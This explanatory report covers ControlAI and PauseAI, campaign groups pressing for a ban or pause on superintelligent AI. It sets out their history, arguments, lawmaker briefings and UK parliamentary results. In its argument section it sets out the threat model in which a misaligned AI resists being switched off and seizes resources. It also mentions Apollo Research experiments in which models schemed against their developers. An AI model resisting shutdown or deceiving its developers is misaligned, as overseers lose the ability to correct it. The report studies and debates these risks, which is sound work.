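# How ControlAI and PauseAI campaign on the risk of human extinction from AI

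## What are ControlAI and PauseAI, and what is the extinction message?

ControlAI and PauseAI are two non-profit groups that want governments to stop companies from building superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. Both started in 2023 and lead with the warning that such AI could kill every human being. ControlAI's staff brief lawmakers and ask them to take a public position, while PauseAI organises volunteers who protest, hand out leaflets and write to politicians.

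### ControlAI

Andrea Miotti founded ControlAI and is its chief executive. According to ControlAI's *Campaign to prevent an international endorsement of further scaling*, the group began in October 2023, shortly before the British government hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its first campaign opposed "responsible scaling policies", in which AI companies promised to add safeguards as their models grew more capable. ControlAI thought these promises left the companies free to build ever stronger models. From December 2023 to June 2024, the group campaigned against realistic AI fakes of people's voices and images, which ControlAI's *Campaign against Deepfakes* proposed to ban.

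ControlAI now focuses on the risk of extinction. In *About Us*, it warns that building superintelligence would put the whole human species at risk. The group operates in Britain as a private company limited by guarantee, a common form for non-profits there, and in the United States as a 501(c)(4), a tax status that allows far more lobbying than charitable status does.

Several of ControlAI's leading figures come from Conjecture, an AI safety company. According to Conjecture's *Our Story*, Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded the company in March 2022. Leahy and Black had earlier co-founded EleutherAI, a volunteer community that released some of the largest openly available language models of the time. Leahy ran Conjecture until 2026, according to Wikipedia's *Connor Leahy*. He is now ControlAI's US director and works from Washington, as Miotti has confirmed. The evidence that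 Miotti was Conjecture's head of strategy and governance is weaker, as it comes from an unreviewed draft article on Wikipedia. Alfour (2026), in *The Spectre haunting the “AI Safety” Community*, claims to have originated ControlAI's main plan. In October 2024, Miotti, Leahy and Alfour wrote *The Compendium*, a guide to why they expect superintelligence to threaten human survival.

ControlAI started its systematic briefings in Britain in November 2024 and has since extended them to the United States, Canada and Germany. It calls Britain its "proof of concept". It also runs local chapters for supporters and offers a tool that helps people write to their representatives, so some of its work resembles PauseAI's.

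### PauseAI

Joep Meindertsma, a Dutch software entrepreneur, put his job on hold and founded PauseAI in Utrecht in May 2023. According to PauseAI's *About Us*, its first action was a protest outside Microsoft's lobbying office in Brussels. The name comes from a March 2023 open letter in which the Future of Life Institute (FLI), an American non-profit concerned with dangerous technologies, asked AI companies to stop training their most powerful models for at least six months. *Pause AI and Stop AI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that FLI is now PauseAI's largest funder.

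PauseAI then protested at Bletchley Park and outside OpenAI's San Francisco headquarters. In May 2024 volunteers in thirteen countries demonstrated before an AI summit in Seoul, and in June 2025 they gathered outside the London office of Google DeepMind, which PauseAI accused of breaking its safety commitments. Turnout is still small for a street movement. In the most recent account by PauseAI's leadership, *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, da Rui and Fournes describe a 2026 march of 300 people in London as the largest AI safety protest so far. They report an organised presence in more than 15 countries and total spending of under $600,000 since 2023.

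Maxime Fournes, who previously worked in quantitative finance, is now chief executive of the global organisation, and Meindertsma chairs its board. National chapters choose their own activities but may not contradict a set of shared documents, and the global organisation can withdraw their right to use the name.

PauseAI US is a separate organisation from the global PauseAI group. Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, founded and runs it. According to PauseAI, the US organisation was registered in California in January 2024. The global group lists Elmore among its chapter leaders, but da Rui and Fournes stress that PauseAI US has different leadership and a different approach, so their figures and plans describe only the global group.

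Both organisations prohibit violence. This rule drew public attention in April 2026, after someone tried to firebomb the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Goldman reports that the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server. PauseAI condemned the attack and said he had never been a member. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher and longtime critic of such groups, told Goldman that talk of imminent extinction can radicalise anxious young people even when nobody calls for violence. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, clearly distinguished violent groups from those that ask for regulation or a pause. He thought that ignoring people's concerns could add to resentment. Elmore had already expelled two activists who wanted to break the law in protest, and they then founded a separate group, Stop AI.

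### The terms and the argument

Artificial superintelligence (ASI), or superintelligence, is AI that far exceeds humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. It is more capable than artificial general intelligence (AGI), a looser term for AI that can do roughly whatever a capable person can. The campaigners' definitions of superintelligence vary. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* describes systems more intelligent than all of humanity combined, while *Superintelligent AI*, the group's home page, describes AI more powerful than any individual, company or nation. The difference would matter in a law, because an AI could outperform every individual expert and still fall short of humanity as a whole.

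Extinction risk is the chance that AI leads to the death of all humans. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or shut down advanced AI systems. It could lead to extinction, but people might also survive it. Disempowerment means that humans survive but lose the power to decide their own future, whether to AI systems or to those who own them.

The argument that superintelligence could kill everyone starts with how developers make AI. They train a model rather than write its aims line by line, and nobody knows how to guarantee that it ends up with the aims they wanted. Researchers call this the alignment problem. A system with the wrong aims would have a reason to keep its makers from switching it off, since it could achieve almost nothing once off, and to gather energy, materials and computing power. If it were far more capable than people, they could not stop it,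 and they might die because they stood in its way or because it used up what they need to live.

ControlAI says more briefly on its home page that superintelligence could arrive before 2030, that no method exists to control it, and that developing it anywhere could therefore end the human race. PauseAI requires every chapter to adopt ten "core positions", including that superintelligence or AGI is likely within a decade and that solving alignment in that time is very unlikely. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that has warned about the problem for over two decades, goes further in *The Problem* (2024), which predicts an "unprecedented catastrophe" if smarter-than-human AI arrives this decade.

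People can accept that nobody can control such a system today and still expect engineers to learn how before anyone builds one. They can also think that an AI with the wrong aims would do great damage without killing everybody. As a result, estimates of the danger vary enormously. PauseAI's *FAQ* cites estimates from AI safety researchers that range from 2% to 97%, with an average of 30%. For AI researchers in general, it cites a mean of about 14% and a median of 5%. PauseAI warns that selection may bias both groups, because people who fear AI tend to go into safety research and people who expect it to do good tend to go into AI.

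PauseAI then asks whether anyone would board an aeroplane if its engineers saw a 14% chance of a crash. The 14% figure is the mean of the researchers' estimates, raised by a minority of very high ones; half of the researchers said 5% or less. Few people would board at 5% either, so the comparison does not depend on the larger number. But it treats the two kinds of estimate alike, even though aircraft engineers have test results and records of past flights, while AI researchers are giving their opinion about a machine that does not exist yet.

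### The CAIS statement

Both groups rely on the authority of other people, above all the signatories of the *Statement on AI Risk*, which the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, published on 30 May 2023. The full statement is one sentence: "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside other ..."

The signatories include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the scientists whose work made modern AI possible, as well as Bill Gates and the US congressman Ted Lieu. The heads of three leading AI companies also signed: Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. CAIS wanted to make the subject easier to raise and to show worried experts how many others shared their worry.

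The company heads were the most useful names on the list for campaigners. A lawmaker may suspect a campaign group of exaggerating, since alarm brings it attention and donations. A company normally gains by reassuring its customers and investors, so a warning from its chief executive is harder to dismiss as self-interested. The lawmaker also does not need an opinion on the alignment problem to see that the people building the technology have signed a warning about the danger.

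The same names can also make people suspicious, because talk of world-ending power might be a way to advertise a product. PauseAI responds that researchers and philosophers had warned of the danger since the early 2000s, when they had no AI to sell, while OpenAI as a company first mentioned it on 22 May 2023, eight days before the CAIS statement. Altman had written about it on a personal blog in 2015, but PauseAI says he then almost never mentioned it explicitly for years, and talked about jobs when the old post came up at a Senate hearing. PauseAI infers that the companies were reacting to other people's warnings, but concedes that nobody can be certain of their motives.

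Campaigners have at times claimed more than the signatories did. ControlAI writes on its home page that top experts see "an extinction risk on par with nuclear war". The signatories said that AI deserves attention alongside nuclear war, but not that the two dangers are equally large. They also did not give a probability, mention superintelligence or endorse a ban. PauseAI describes OpenAI's strategy as reaching superintelligence first, because OpenAI considers a pause impossible.

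### A prohibition or a pause

ControlAI's response to the danger is the Direct Institutional Plan, which it dates from March 2025. The first step is to design policies against superintelligence and the technologies that lead to it. The second is to inform every relevant person in the democratic process, including lawmakers, officials and journalists, and convince them to take a stance. Anyone may carry out the plan in their own country without ControlAI's involvement.

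The group drew up most of the policies in *A Narrow Path*, a report that Miotti published in October 2024, and then adapted them for individual countries. There are four main measures:

- A ban on the deliberate development of superintelligence.
- A ban on dangerous capabilities and precursors, such as hacking and automated AI research. An AI that can do AI research might produce a stronger successor with little human involvement.
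- A duty on companies to demonstrate, before they run an AI, that it will not use forbidden capabilities.
- A licensing system for advanced AI development.

The word "deliberate" in the first measure would leave a gap on its own, because a company could say it never meant to build a superintelligence. The ban on precursors narrows that gap by forbidding abilities that regulators could test for before a system became superintelligent. The third measure puts the burden of proof on the company, though it assumes that reliable tests exist. ControlAI wants individual countries to pass such laws first and then build support for an international treaty. Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments in September to act without waiting for "another warning shot".

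PauseAI asks for a pause on the development of the most advanced general-purpose AI, backed by a binding international treaty. Most existing AI would remain legal. The pause would last until developers can build provably safe AI and the public has democratic control over it. As written, this demand is broader than ControlAI's first measure, since it would halt the next generation of leading models whether or not anyone considers them superintelligent. ControlAI's bans on precursors and its licensing system would also restrict some of those models.

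PauseAI's pause and ControlAI's prohibition may not differ much in length. PauseAI doubts that anyone will solve alignment within a decade, so its conditions could keep the pause in force for many years. ControlAI's Miotti leaves open whether people might one day build superintelligence safely under better institutions, but he thinks a global ban must come first. The groups differ more on whether one country should act before the others. ControlAI is content for one country to legislate first, whereas da Rui and Fournes insist that PauseAI never asks for a unilateral pause, partly to answer the objection that China would win if the West stopped.

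They also see different obstacles. Alfour thinks most politicians have never heard of superintelligence or its danger, so the obvious remedy is to brief them. Da Rui and Fournes think a politician can hear an excellent briefing, believe it and still do nothing, because no voters are asking for action. They cite Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament who agreed with PauseAI at a conference in Brussels but asked for more public support. They think the two groups need each other because ControlAI supplies the proposals and PauseAI supplies the voters.

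Deciding how many reasons to give those voters is harder. ControlAI refuses to support policies that do not address extinction, such as a moratorium on data centres, and Miotti says the group keeps its message on superintelligence to avoid joining a general movement against technology. PauseAI also puts catastrophe first, but it acknowledges bias, disinformation and lost jobs in its core positions, and da Rui and Fournes want to unite people around threats to "self-determination and freedom". In October 2025 FLI, PauseAI's largest funder, published a Statement on Superintelligence that set such harms beside extinction. A message about extinction alone ties the demand for a ban to a single reason, but people then have to act on an event that nobody has ever seen. Adding harms such as the loss of jobs, freedom, dignity or control gives more people a reason to join, but some of them may then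 settle for retraining schemes or limits on data centres, which would not stop anyone from building superintelligence.

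## Why do the two groups put extinction first?

ControlAI once campaigned on a different AI harm, and PauseAI tried to recruit people by raising several harms. Both came to think that their campaigns should put extinction first. ControlAI gave its fullest reasons in April 2026, in a funding plan by Miotti, Amadori and Alfour, *Preventing extinction from ASI on a $50M yearly budget*. They estimated that $50 million a year would give about a 10% chance of an international ban on superintelligence, and $500 million about 30%. They say these percentages are mostly gut feeling.

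### Have lawmakers simply not heard?

Alfour's February 2026 essay describes campaigning as a series of steps: getting people's attention, informing them, persuading them, and then getting them to act. ControlAI more or less skips persuasion, which Alfour found the easiest step because people already care about staying alive. Miotti and colleagues report more than 300 meetings with lawmakers, most of whom had never heard anyone explain the risk and did not know of the CAIS statement. Miotti and colleagues blame the experts, many of whom admit their fears at parties in the San Francisco Bay Area but keep quiet in public. Even the CAIS statement has limited force, because politicians expect someone who fears that everyone will die to say so more than once.

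Policy experts warned Alfour that extinction was outside the "Overton window", the range of ideas politicians can discuss without seeming odd, and some advised ControlAI to work on current issues instead. More than a hundred British lawmakers have since backed the group's campaign statement, so the warning was too pessimistic.

Showing that ignorance is the main obstacle is harder. Some very well-informed people reject the danger outright. *ASI existential risk* quotes Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and then Meta's chief AI scientist, who called talk of the danger "preposterous", and Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, who could not see how superintelligence would lead to extinction. A lawmaker briefed by ControlAI may next hear from one of these scientists, and then has to decide whom to believe.

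One critic of Alfour's essay thought that information might be enough to get politicians to sign a vague statement, but that they would have to accept the whole worldview behind a law that stops companies from making a lot of money. The critic added that many important people seemed to have read *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, without much visible effect. Alfour replied that he wants a series of public political acts, each harder than the last. This would test the objection, because lawmakers who only lacked information should keep agreeing as the requests get harder.

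Alfour also accuses much of the AI safety field of inventing respectable alternatives to telling people about extinction, such as testing models for dangerous behaviour, a habit he calls "the Spectre". Another critic looked up five of the British MPs who had signed and found only one speech on superintelligence, by Ben Lake. Lake drew heavily on experiments by Apollo, an organisation that tests AI models, so he was relying on the kind of work Alfour dismisses. The critic thought it was still unclear whether asking for a moratorium achieves more than asking for better testing.

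Alfour answered that the essay was mainly about honesty. In his view, people who work on AI policy and believe that AI might kill everyone ought to say so, even if they think talking about another subject would achieve more. This reason for leading with extinction does not depend on results. But it applies only to people whose main fear is extinction, since someone who worries most about jobs is being honest when they talk about jobs.

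### Why ControlAI thinks other worries are not enough

ControlAI expects a ban to require sacrifices. According to Miotti and colleagues, it would slow down general-purpose AI, and countries would give up economic and military advantages. They would also have to reward or pressure any government that refused to join. Officials will therefore look for a less demanding measure, and ControlAI assumes that only people who think their survival depends on a ban will reject that substitute. People who vaguely dislike AI might accept a weak law and stop pushing for a ban.

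The plan is also to spread awareness throughout society. Colleagues, families, the news, parliaments and polls all influence people in government, who can easily ignore a demand from one small faction.

Miotti and colleagues treat the environmental movement as a warning. They say it welcomed anyone with warm feelings about nature, became entangled with anti-capitalist groups, and ended up opposing nuclear power, carbon capture and market-based policies that would have helped with climate change. This summary is harsh, because the movement has had real successes. A commenter on the plan, which first appeared as *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, pointed to the limits that governments placed on damage to the ozone layer. The ozone treaty had a narrow target, which fits ControlAI's argument. But manufacturers could also sell substitutes for the chemicals they gave up, an advantage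 that a ban on superintelligence lacks.

ControlAI builds its focus on extinction risk into its staff's targets. A lawmaker's public declaration counts only if it specifically covers extinction risk and comes after a ControlAI briefing. The group considers it a failure if staff spend time promoting "job loss", "AI ethics" or "autonomous weapons". This rule stops staff from drifting towards easier subjects that would raise their numbers. It also means nobody at ControlAI is trying another message, so the group's own figures cannot show whether one would work better.

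Advertising gives a more practical reason to focus on one subject, although Miotti and colleagues do not make this argument in their plan. They expect that people need to see a message at least seven to ten times to remember it. With a $50 million budget, they expect roughly two billion ad views in the United States. Spread evenly, that is seven or eight views per adult, about enough for people to remember one message, and their cautious estimate is only three. Each added subject would leave fewer views for the others.

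The weak point is the step from knowing about the risk to demanding a ban. The company heads who signed the CAIS statement knew about the risk and kept building AI. An OpenAI employee in a forum discussion called dangerous superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity, but thought the odds of catastrophe in the next few decades were tiny. The employee opposed a pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits, and because computing power would accumulate in the meantime and allow a sudden leap once the pause ended. To persuade someone like this, ControlAI would also have to show that the danger is close and that no less drastic precaution would be enough.

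### Does anybody gain from superintelligence?

Miotti and colleagues call their campaign "an asymmetric war". In the United States in 2024, campaigns on abortion cost roughly $400 million and those on legalising marijuana about $185 million, because each camp had to match the other. But extinction would kill people regardless of their wealth, party or country. Miotti and colleagues therefore expect little conflict between parties or between governments, and think only an "extreme minority" would knowingly gamble on extinction to get superintelligence.

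People who don't want to die can still disagree about a ban, because developing AI risks extinction but might also bring benefits. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and expects AI to cure most diseases can reasonably oppose a ban. In reply to *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI*, a ControlAI post from June 2026, a reader similarly wrote that someone who expects careful development to go well might want the option of a pause later, but would see one now as an "opportunity cost catastrophe".

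Some people also stand to lose money, and they have organised. Miotti notes that one American political fund, backed by OpenAI's Greg Brockman and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, has raised more than $125 million to spend against candidates who favour regulating AI. Amadori, who co-wrote the plan, estimates the industry's lobbying at hundreds of millions of dollars. He expects it to spread doubt about the danger, since nobody can easily argue in favour of extinction. Doubt may be enough for the companies, and a campaign against opponents with that much money starts to look like the costly contests that the plan contrasts itself with.

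Warnings about AI might also encourage governments to build it, because politicians who come to believe that AI could be a superweapon may want one. A critic of the April plan argued that such warnings had already led powerful people to build AI. Elon Musk, for example, worried about the danger and then helped to start OpenAI. The critic concluded that a movement against AI should draw its strength from ordinary people and be ready to overrule those at the top.

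Amadori replied that founders such as Altman and Amodei had simply continued their existing careers, as an entrepreneur and a researcher. Democracies involve many more people in decisions, which should favour caution if those people understand the risk. Amadori also argued that superintelligence would not empower whoever built it, because it would escape their control. Much therefore depends on lawmakers absorbing the whole message. A minister who remembers that superintelligence would be immensely powerful, but forgets that nobody could control it, could take the message as a reason to race to build it.

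When another commenter said that politics had worked reasonably well for limiting atomic weapons, someone replied that politics had also created them. Amadori eventually stopped weighing such points, arguing that everyone dies without a ban and that the only plan for a ban Amadori has ever seen involves mass awareness. That settles the matter for anyone who shares Amadori's view of the danger, but for anyone less certain, the chance of starting an arms race remains a serious drawback. The plan allows for the possibility that China stays out and other countries have to deter it, so it does not rely entirely on shared interests.

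### The deepfakes campaign and the accusation against ControlAI

ControlAI has not always followed its own advice. In 2023 and 2024 it campaigned against deepfakes, warning that anyone with internet access could make one from a single photo or a ten-second voice clip. The campaign page focused on sexual abuse material, fraud and harassment. Miotti and colleagues describe the campaign as a sincere effort on a real problem, and say that ControlAI has focused only on extinction since the end of 2024. Alfour's essay gives a more practical explanation, that short campaigns helped to get the group's funding started, and both accounts may be true. ControlAI then raised enough money for a long campaign on superintelligence.

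Oliver Habryka runs LessWrong, the online forum where much of this argument takes place. In the discussion of Alfour's essay, he called the deepfakes campaign misleading, saying it exaggerated the harm and cited "extremely cherry-picked statistics". He guessed that ControlAI's leaders had acted in bad faith and mostly wanted to slow AI down. Alfour replied that a campaign page is written for the public, that the full arguments were in a separate report, and that Habryka had never sent him his case against the policy.

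In a later thread, Habryka went further. As Amadori quotes him, he accused ControlAI's leaders of being "quite consistently deceptive" and of "strategic conflation of AI existential risk with other issues" to win political battles. Amadori says that when people pressed Habryka for evidence, he cited the deepfakes campaign and a private call in 2023, on which Alfour had asked the LessWrong team to moderate two comments he considered "unreasonably mean". Habryka treated this request as evidence that Alfour had pushed people to be coy about extinction. Amadori, who was not on the call and had not asked those involved for their side, thought one private request mattered little compared with years of public work. Amadori is an opponent summarizing Habryka's case, and Habryka might put it differently.

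Miotti answered with a list of times ControlAI's leaders had spoken publicly about extinction. It runs from his article in *TIME* and Leahy's address to the House of Lords in 2023 to testimony before the Canadian parliament and several media appearances in 2026. He added that a group with extinction on its home page would struggle to confuse anyone about its aims.

The list is a good answer to the charge that they hid their views, but a weaker one on deepfakes, because a group can be open about extinction and still exaggerate another problem that might slow the same companies down. None of the examples that Miotti dates to a particular month falls between October 2023 and October 2024, a period that includes the whole deepfakes campaign, although he offered them only as a selection. Outsiders cannot check whether the leaders privately thought deepfakes deserved a ban. The current rule against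 other subjects at least makes a repeat less likely, and one of Alfour's sharpest critics was glad that ControlAI had dropped the issue.

### How PauseAI came to the same view

PauseAI came to put extinction first partly because it had tried starting with other issues. A newcomer to LessWrong had suggested that campaigners start with jobs, deepfakes and concentrated power, because people who hear about extinction first either stare blankly or despair. A staff member at the global PauseAI group replied that they had once believed something similar. They had expected people who joined for any reason to become concerned about extinction eventually, much as people who become vegan for the environment often come to share the moral concerns about animals.

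The staff member persuaded the organisers of a Facebook group called "Artists Against Generative AI", with about 80,000 members, to share PauseAI's material, but got "literally zero uptake". A few media campaigns about copyright also attracted little attention. After about a year, the staff member decided that extinction should be "front-and-centre" in everything PauseAI did, reasoning that even if the other campaigns had succeeded, they would have built momentum in the wrong direction.

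This is weak evidence, because the staff member was not sure why the appeals had failed, and nobody tested whether the same artists would have liked a message about extinction any better. The appeals may have failed because PauseAI had little to offer the artists. A pause on new models would not stop the existing image generators that many artists object to.

PauseAI still uses current events to get attention. At its 2025 protest over Google DeepMind's safety commitments, the signs, speeches and a comic sketch presented extinction as a major reason to care. The staff member considered this an acceptable compromise because the broken promises were real and easy to explain.

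PauseAI takes a similar approach in its guidance for spokespeople, advising them, "Don't lead with science fiction." It tells them to begin with AI that people already see, such as programs that write emails, generate images or replace customer service workers, and then explain that companies are building far more powerful systems. After that, they should cover the speed of progress, the short time left to act and the lack of any known way to make such systems safe. This opening mentions lost jobs as evidence of what AI can already do, not as a harm the speaker promises to prevent. To support the claims about speed, PauseAI cites predictions by OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic themselves.

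Keeping volunteers focused on extinction takes work. A founding director of PauseAI Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI, and sees a real danger that PauseAI could become a general anti-AI group. The Australian chapter therefore makes extinction its core message to politicians and journalists. When somebody raises data centres, it sticks to the facts and returns to extinction. A commenter who works on AI safety research found this quite different from what they had seen of PauseAI in Britain, so chapters may differ in how strict they are.

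Another commenter passed on a related worry, without fully sharing it, that more skilful political operators might take control of a large group of people who oppose AI. These operators might be AI companies that write themselves an exemption for "safety research" and shut out their rivals. PauseAI's leadership acknowledged that the threat was real, but replied that a clear demand, well-trained organisers and close ties between chapters would make the movement harder to capture.

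### Why PauseAI US welcomes other reasons

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US sees much less need to filter people by motive. Someone who doubted that AI would cause extinction, but worried about misinformation, plagiarism, lost jobs and damage to the climate, asked what her movement had to offer. Elmore answered that PauseAI US is a coalition of people who want to pause the training of the most advanced AI "for whatever reason they may have". She listed artists worried about copyright, actors protecting their digital likenesses, diplomats concerned about inequality between rich and poor countries, and activists against climate change and deepfakes. Her own greatest fear is extinction, and she also worries that AI systems might be able to suffer.

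Elmore argues that a pause helps with all of these dangers at once, so nobody has to decide which matters most. ControlAI tries to prevent half-measures by making sure everyone shares the same reason, while Elmore relies on everyone making the same demand. Her approach could work as long as a pause is the only thing on offer. If a government instead proposed payments to artists, or a law to protect actors' likenesses, part of her coalition would have a good reason to accept, while the people who joined because of the risk of extinction would still want a pause.

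## What do they tell lawmakers, and what has followed?

ControlAI's work in Britain depends on briefings of about 45 minutes, usually for one lawmaker at a time. Leticia García Martínez, a policy adviser at the group, briefed more than 70 lawmakers between late 2024 and mid-May 2025. About a third were MPs, a similar share sat in the House of Lords, and the rest belonged to the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures.

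### The briefing

*What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* describes how García Martínez first looked for parliamentarians with a known interest in AI, which was slow. Writing to those with no known interest worked better than she expected, provided she kept following up. MPs typically have three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, so hardly anyone in these offices has time to study AI. One staff member told her that ChatGPT was only good for chicken recipes. She estimates that 80–85% of the parliamentarians knew only a little about AI, mostly from using chatbots for simple tasks.

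Before making any argument, she quotes the CAIS statement, hands over the list of signatories, explains who Hinton and Bengio are, and points out the heads of the AI companies. If she simply said that AI might cause extinction, the lawmaker would ask how, and she thinks an adviser from a campaign group lacks the authority to answer convincingly. She then explains how developers train AI and why they cannot be sure what it will do, citing experiments in which Apollo Research found AI models scheming against their developers. Ben Lake may have learned of Apollo's work from a briefing.

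The pitch also compares AI with other dangerous industries. Engineers must show that a bridge can carry several times its expected load, and drug companies must test a medicine in stages before they sell it. García Martínez asks why AI companies should be exempt. Lawmakers can easily repeat this argument to colleagues, which is one of her aims. But it supports a licensing system better than a ban, because regulators approve bridges and medicines that pass. To support a ban on these grounds, a lawmaker would also have to believe that no superintelligence could pass such a test today.

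Some lawmakers suspect that company heads exaggerate the danger to attract investors. García Martínez calls this a fair concern, but replies that scientists have given the same warning and that Hinton left Google to speak about it. Some company employees were also willing to lose millions of dollars in shares to speak publicly. People willing to give up that much money probably mean what they say, though they could still be wrong about the technology.

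The meeting ends with a request for public support. García Martínez looks for signatures, introductions to colleagues and offers to host events. She does not trust compliments, since parliamentarians are too polite to tell a visitor that a meeting wasted their time.

### What a signature commits a lawmaker to

ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* has three short paragraphs. In the first, the signatories report that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and company heads "have stated" that reducing the risk of extinction should be a global priority. It is true that they have stated this, whether or not the lawmaker agrees with them.

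The second paragraph praises specialised AI for science and medicine, then adds, "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." The signatories state this as their own view, and the word "would" makes no exception for a superintelligence built safely. But they could believe this without expecting anyone to lose control of it, for example if they fear that a hostile government would use it as a weapon.

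In the last paragraph, the signatories ask Britain to deliver "on its promise to introduce binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems". Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat supporter of the campaign, dates that promise to July 2024, just after Labour took office. A Labour MP can therefore sign without contradicting party policy.

Lawmakers who sign agree that superintelligence threatens security and call for binding rules. They can sign without supporting a ban or a pause, or believing that AI could kill everyone. García Martínez writes only that supporters "acknowledged the concern" about extinction.

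The wording that signatories endorse is compatible with a wide range of policies. Baroness Berger, a Labour peer who leads the campaign in Parliament, told Ahmed (2026), in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, that AI could threaten humanity's existence. But she defined success as formal recognition of that threat, guardrails, and "serious and significant investment" in Britain's own AI. A signatory can consistently want all three, even though the investment would fund more AI development.

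### How many have signed

By May 2025, one in three of the lawmakers García Martínez had met supported the campaign. Andrea Miotti (2026) reported more than 110 supporters by January 2026 and a rate of about one in two. The most detailed figures are in an assessment of the campaign that lgonza co-wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum. It gives 125 supporters on 5 May 2026, 93 at Westminster and 32 in the devolved legislatures, and a conversion rate of about 48.5%. Ahmed still put the total at "more than 125" at the end of July.

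The conversion rate covers only lawmakers who accepted a meeting and had not already backed the campaign. At that rate, the roughly 160 meetings that lgonza reports would account for about 78 of the 125 supporters, so the other 47 or so presumably signed without being persuaded in a briefing. Better briefings could explain the rise from a third to a half, but a lawmaker also takes less of a risk by joining a hundred colleagues than by going first.

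The assessment compares ControlAI with eight other British campaigns and rates it among the fastest and most efficient. Its authors belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and was founded partly by ControlAI staff. They took much of their data from ControlAI and let ControlAI comment on a draft. They disclose all this and invite criticism.

Their comparison mixes MPs with peers, local councillors and members of the public. Counting only MPs makes ControlAI look less exceptional. The yearly rates below are based on the assessment's figures and the assumption that half of ControlAI's 93 Westminster supporters are MPs.

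| Campaign | What MPs supported | MPs | Period | MPs per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | Campaign statement | About 46 | 16 months | About 35 |
| Zero Hour | A climate and nature bill | 192 | 5.5 years | About 35 |
| People's Pledge | A referendum on the EU | 87 | 12 months | 87 |
| The Big Ask | A motion for a climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | About 118 |

ControlAI recruited MPs as fast as Zero Hour, but the other two campaigns were much faster. Those two had advantages, since many MPs already cared about Europe or the climate, and the Big Ask got around 200,000 people to write to Parliament. ControlAI started with no parliamentary contacts, a subject few MPs knew, and about three staff working on British lawmakers, and its result is still good for such a small team.

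A critic of Alfour's essay objected that only 35 of the 112 supporters at the time were MPs. The critic added that a few dozen signatures on a worried statement about AI might be easy to get, since 33 MPs had signed a motion about the dangers of chatbots. ControlAI's published list later included 44 MPs, about 7% of the House of Commons.

### Debates in the House of Lords

Two debates in January 2026 show what supporters did after signing. According to the transcript on Parallel Parliament (2026), a site that republishes the official record, Lord Fairfax of Cameron opened the first on 8 January and thanked ControlAI for helping him prepare his speech. He asked the government to "publicly recognise that superintelligence poses an extinction threat to humanity", prevent its development in Britain and seek an international ban. Some speakers had other concerns. Baroness Kidron warned about dependence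 on American technology companies, and Baroness Foster spoke about talking teddy bears as well as superintelligence.

Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, who also thanked ControlAI, opened the debate on 29 January by asking about an international moratorium. According to the Parallel Parliament transcript, Lord Strasburger and the Bishop of Hereford supported one, but several peers who took the danger seriously did not. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president, and Lord Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce it. Lord Markham accepted that knowledgeable people put the risk at around 10%, but worried more that North Korea or al-Qaeda would build superintelligence first if the West stopped. These peers knew about the danger but doubted the proposed remedy, which is some evidence against ControlAI's view that lawmakers mainly lack information.

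ControlAI's influence is clear in the speeches. García Martínez recommends the line "AI is grown, not built" and Amodei's remark that people understand perhaps 3% of how AI systems work. In the first debate, Foster said that AI systems are grown, and Lord Goldsmith quoted the 3% figure. Clement-Jones used both in the second. But some of ControlAI's most active allies were already familiar with the subject. Fairfax had first spoken about it in the Lords in his twenties, and Clement-Jones had co-chaired a parliamentary group on AI for nine years.

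Ministers conceded little. In both debates they defended the policy of regulating most AI where people use it, and neither minister mentioned extinction. Berger asked about superintelligence again on 3 February. According to Parallel Parliament's transcript, Lord Leong replied that some experts expected AI to exceed human capabilities by 2030. The government told the Lords that month that it would "legislate where necessary", according to Westminster Brief.

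### From a kill switch to a ban

The first attempt to change the law came on 18 March 2026, when the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed amendment NC12, which he had drafted with ControlAI's input, to a government bill on cyber security. It would let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency, such as one that threatened large-scale loss of life. The minister would also have to report on possible causes of such emergencies, including superintelligence. Eleven MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored the amendment. In July, Sobel was urging the Lords to take up the idea, which suggests that the Commons had not adopted it.

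Sobel then introduced a bill to ban superintelligence on 8 September. ControlAI had written the text. In the draft that the group published, ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a superintelligence is an AI system that could seriously damage national security because it can overpower or evade the government, armed forces, intelligence services and police. The main provisions are:

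- **A ban on development:** anyone who develops such a system intentionally or recklessly could go to prison for life. Covering recklessness closes the gap that a ban on "deliberate" development would leave.
- **Limits on precursors:** automated AI research would become a crime, and developers would have to take precautions against improving abilities such as hacking and manipulation.
- **Large fines:** companies could pay £18 million or 10% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.
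- **A treaty:** the government would have to seek a worldwide ban.

The draft does not contain the word "extinction". ControlAI opens its briefings with the risk that AI could kill everyone, but the law it asks for is about national security. This makes legal sense, because a court could more easily assess whether an AI system can defeat the police than whether it might end the human race. The change also lets MPs support the ban without taking a position on extinction. In the speech quoted in Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*, Sobel talked about sovereignty and described a "rogue power stationed inside our data centres".

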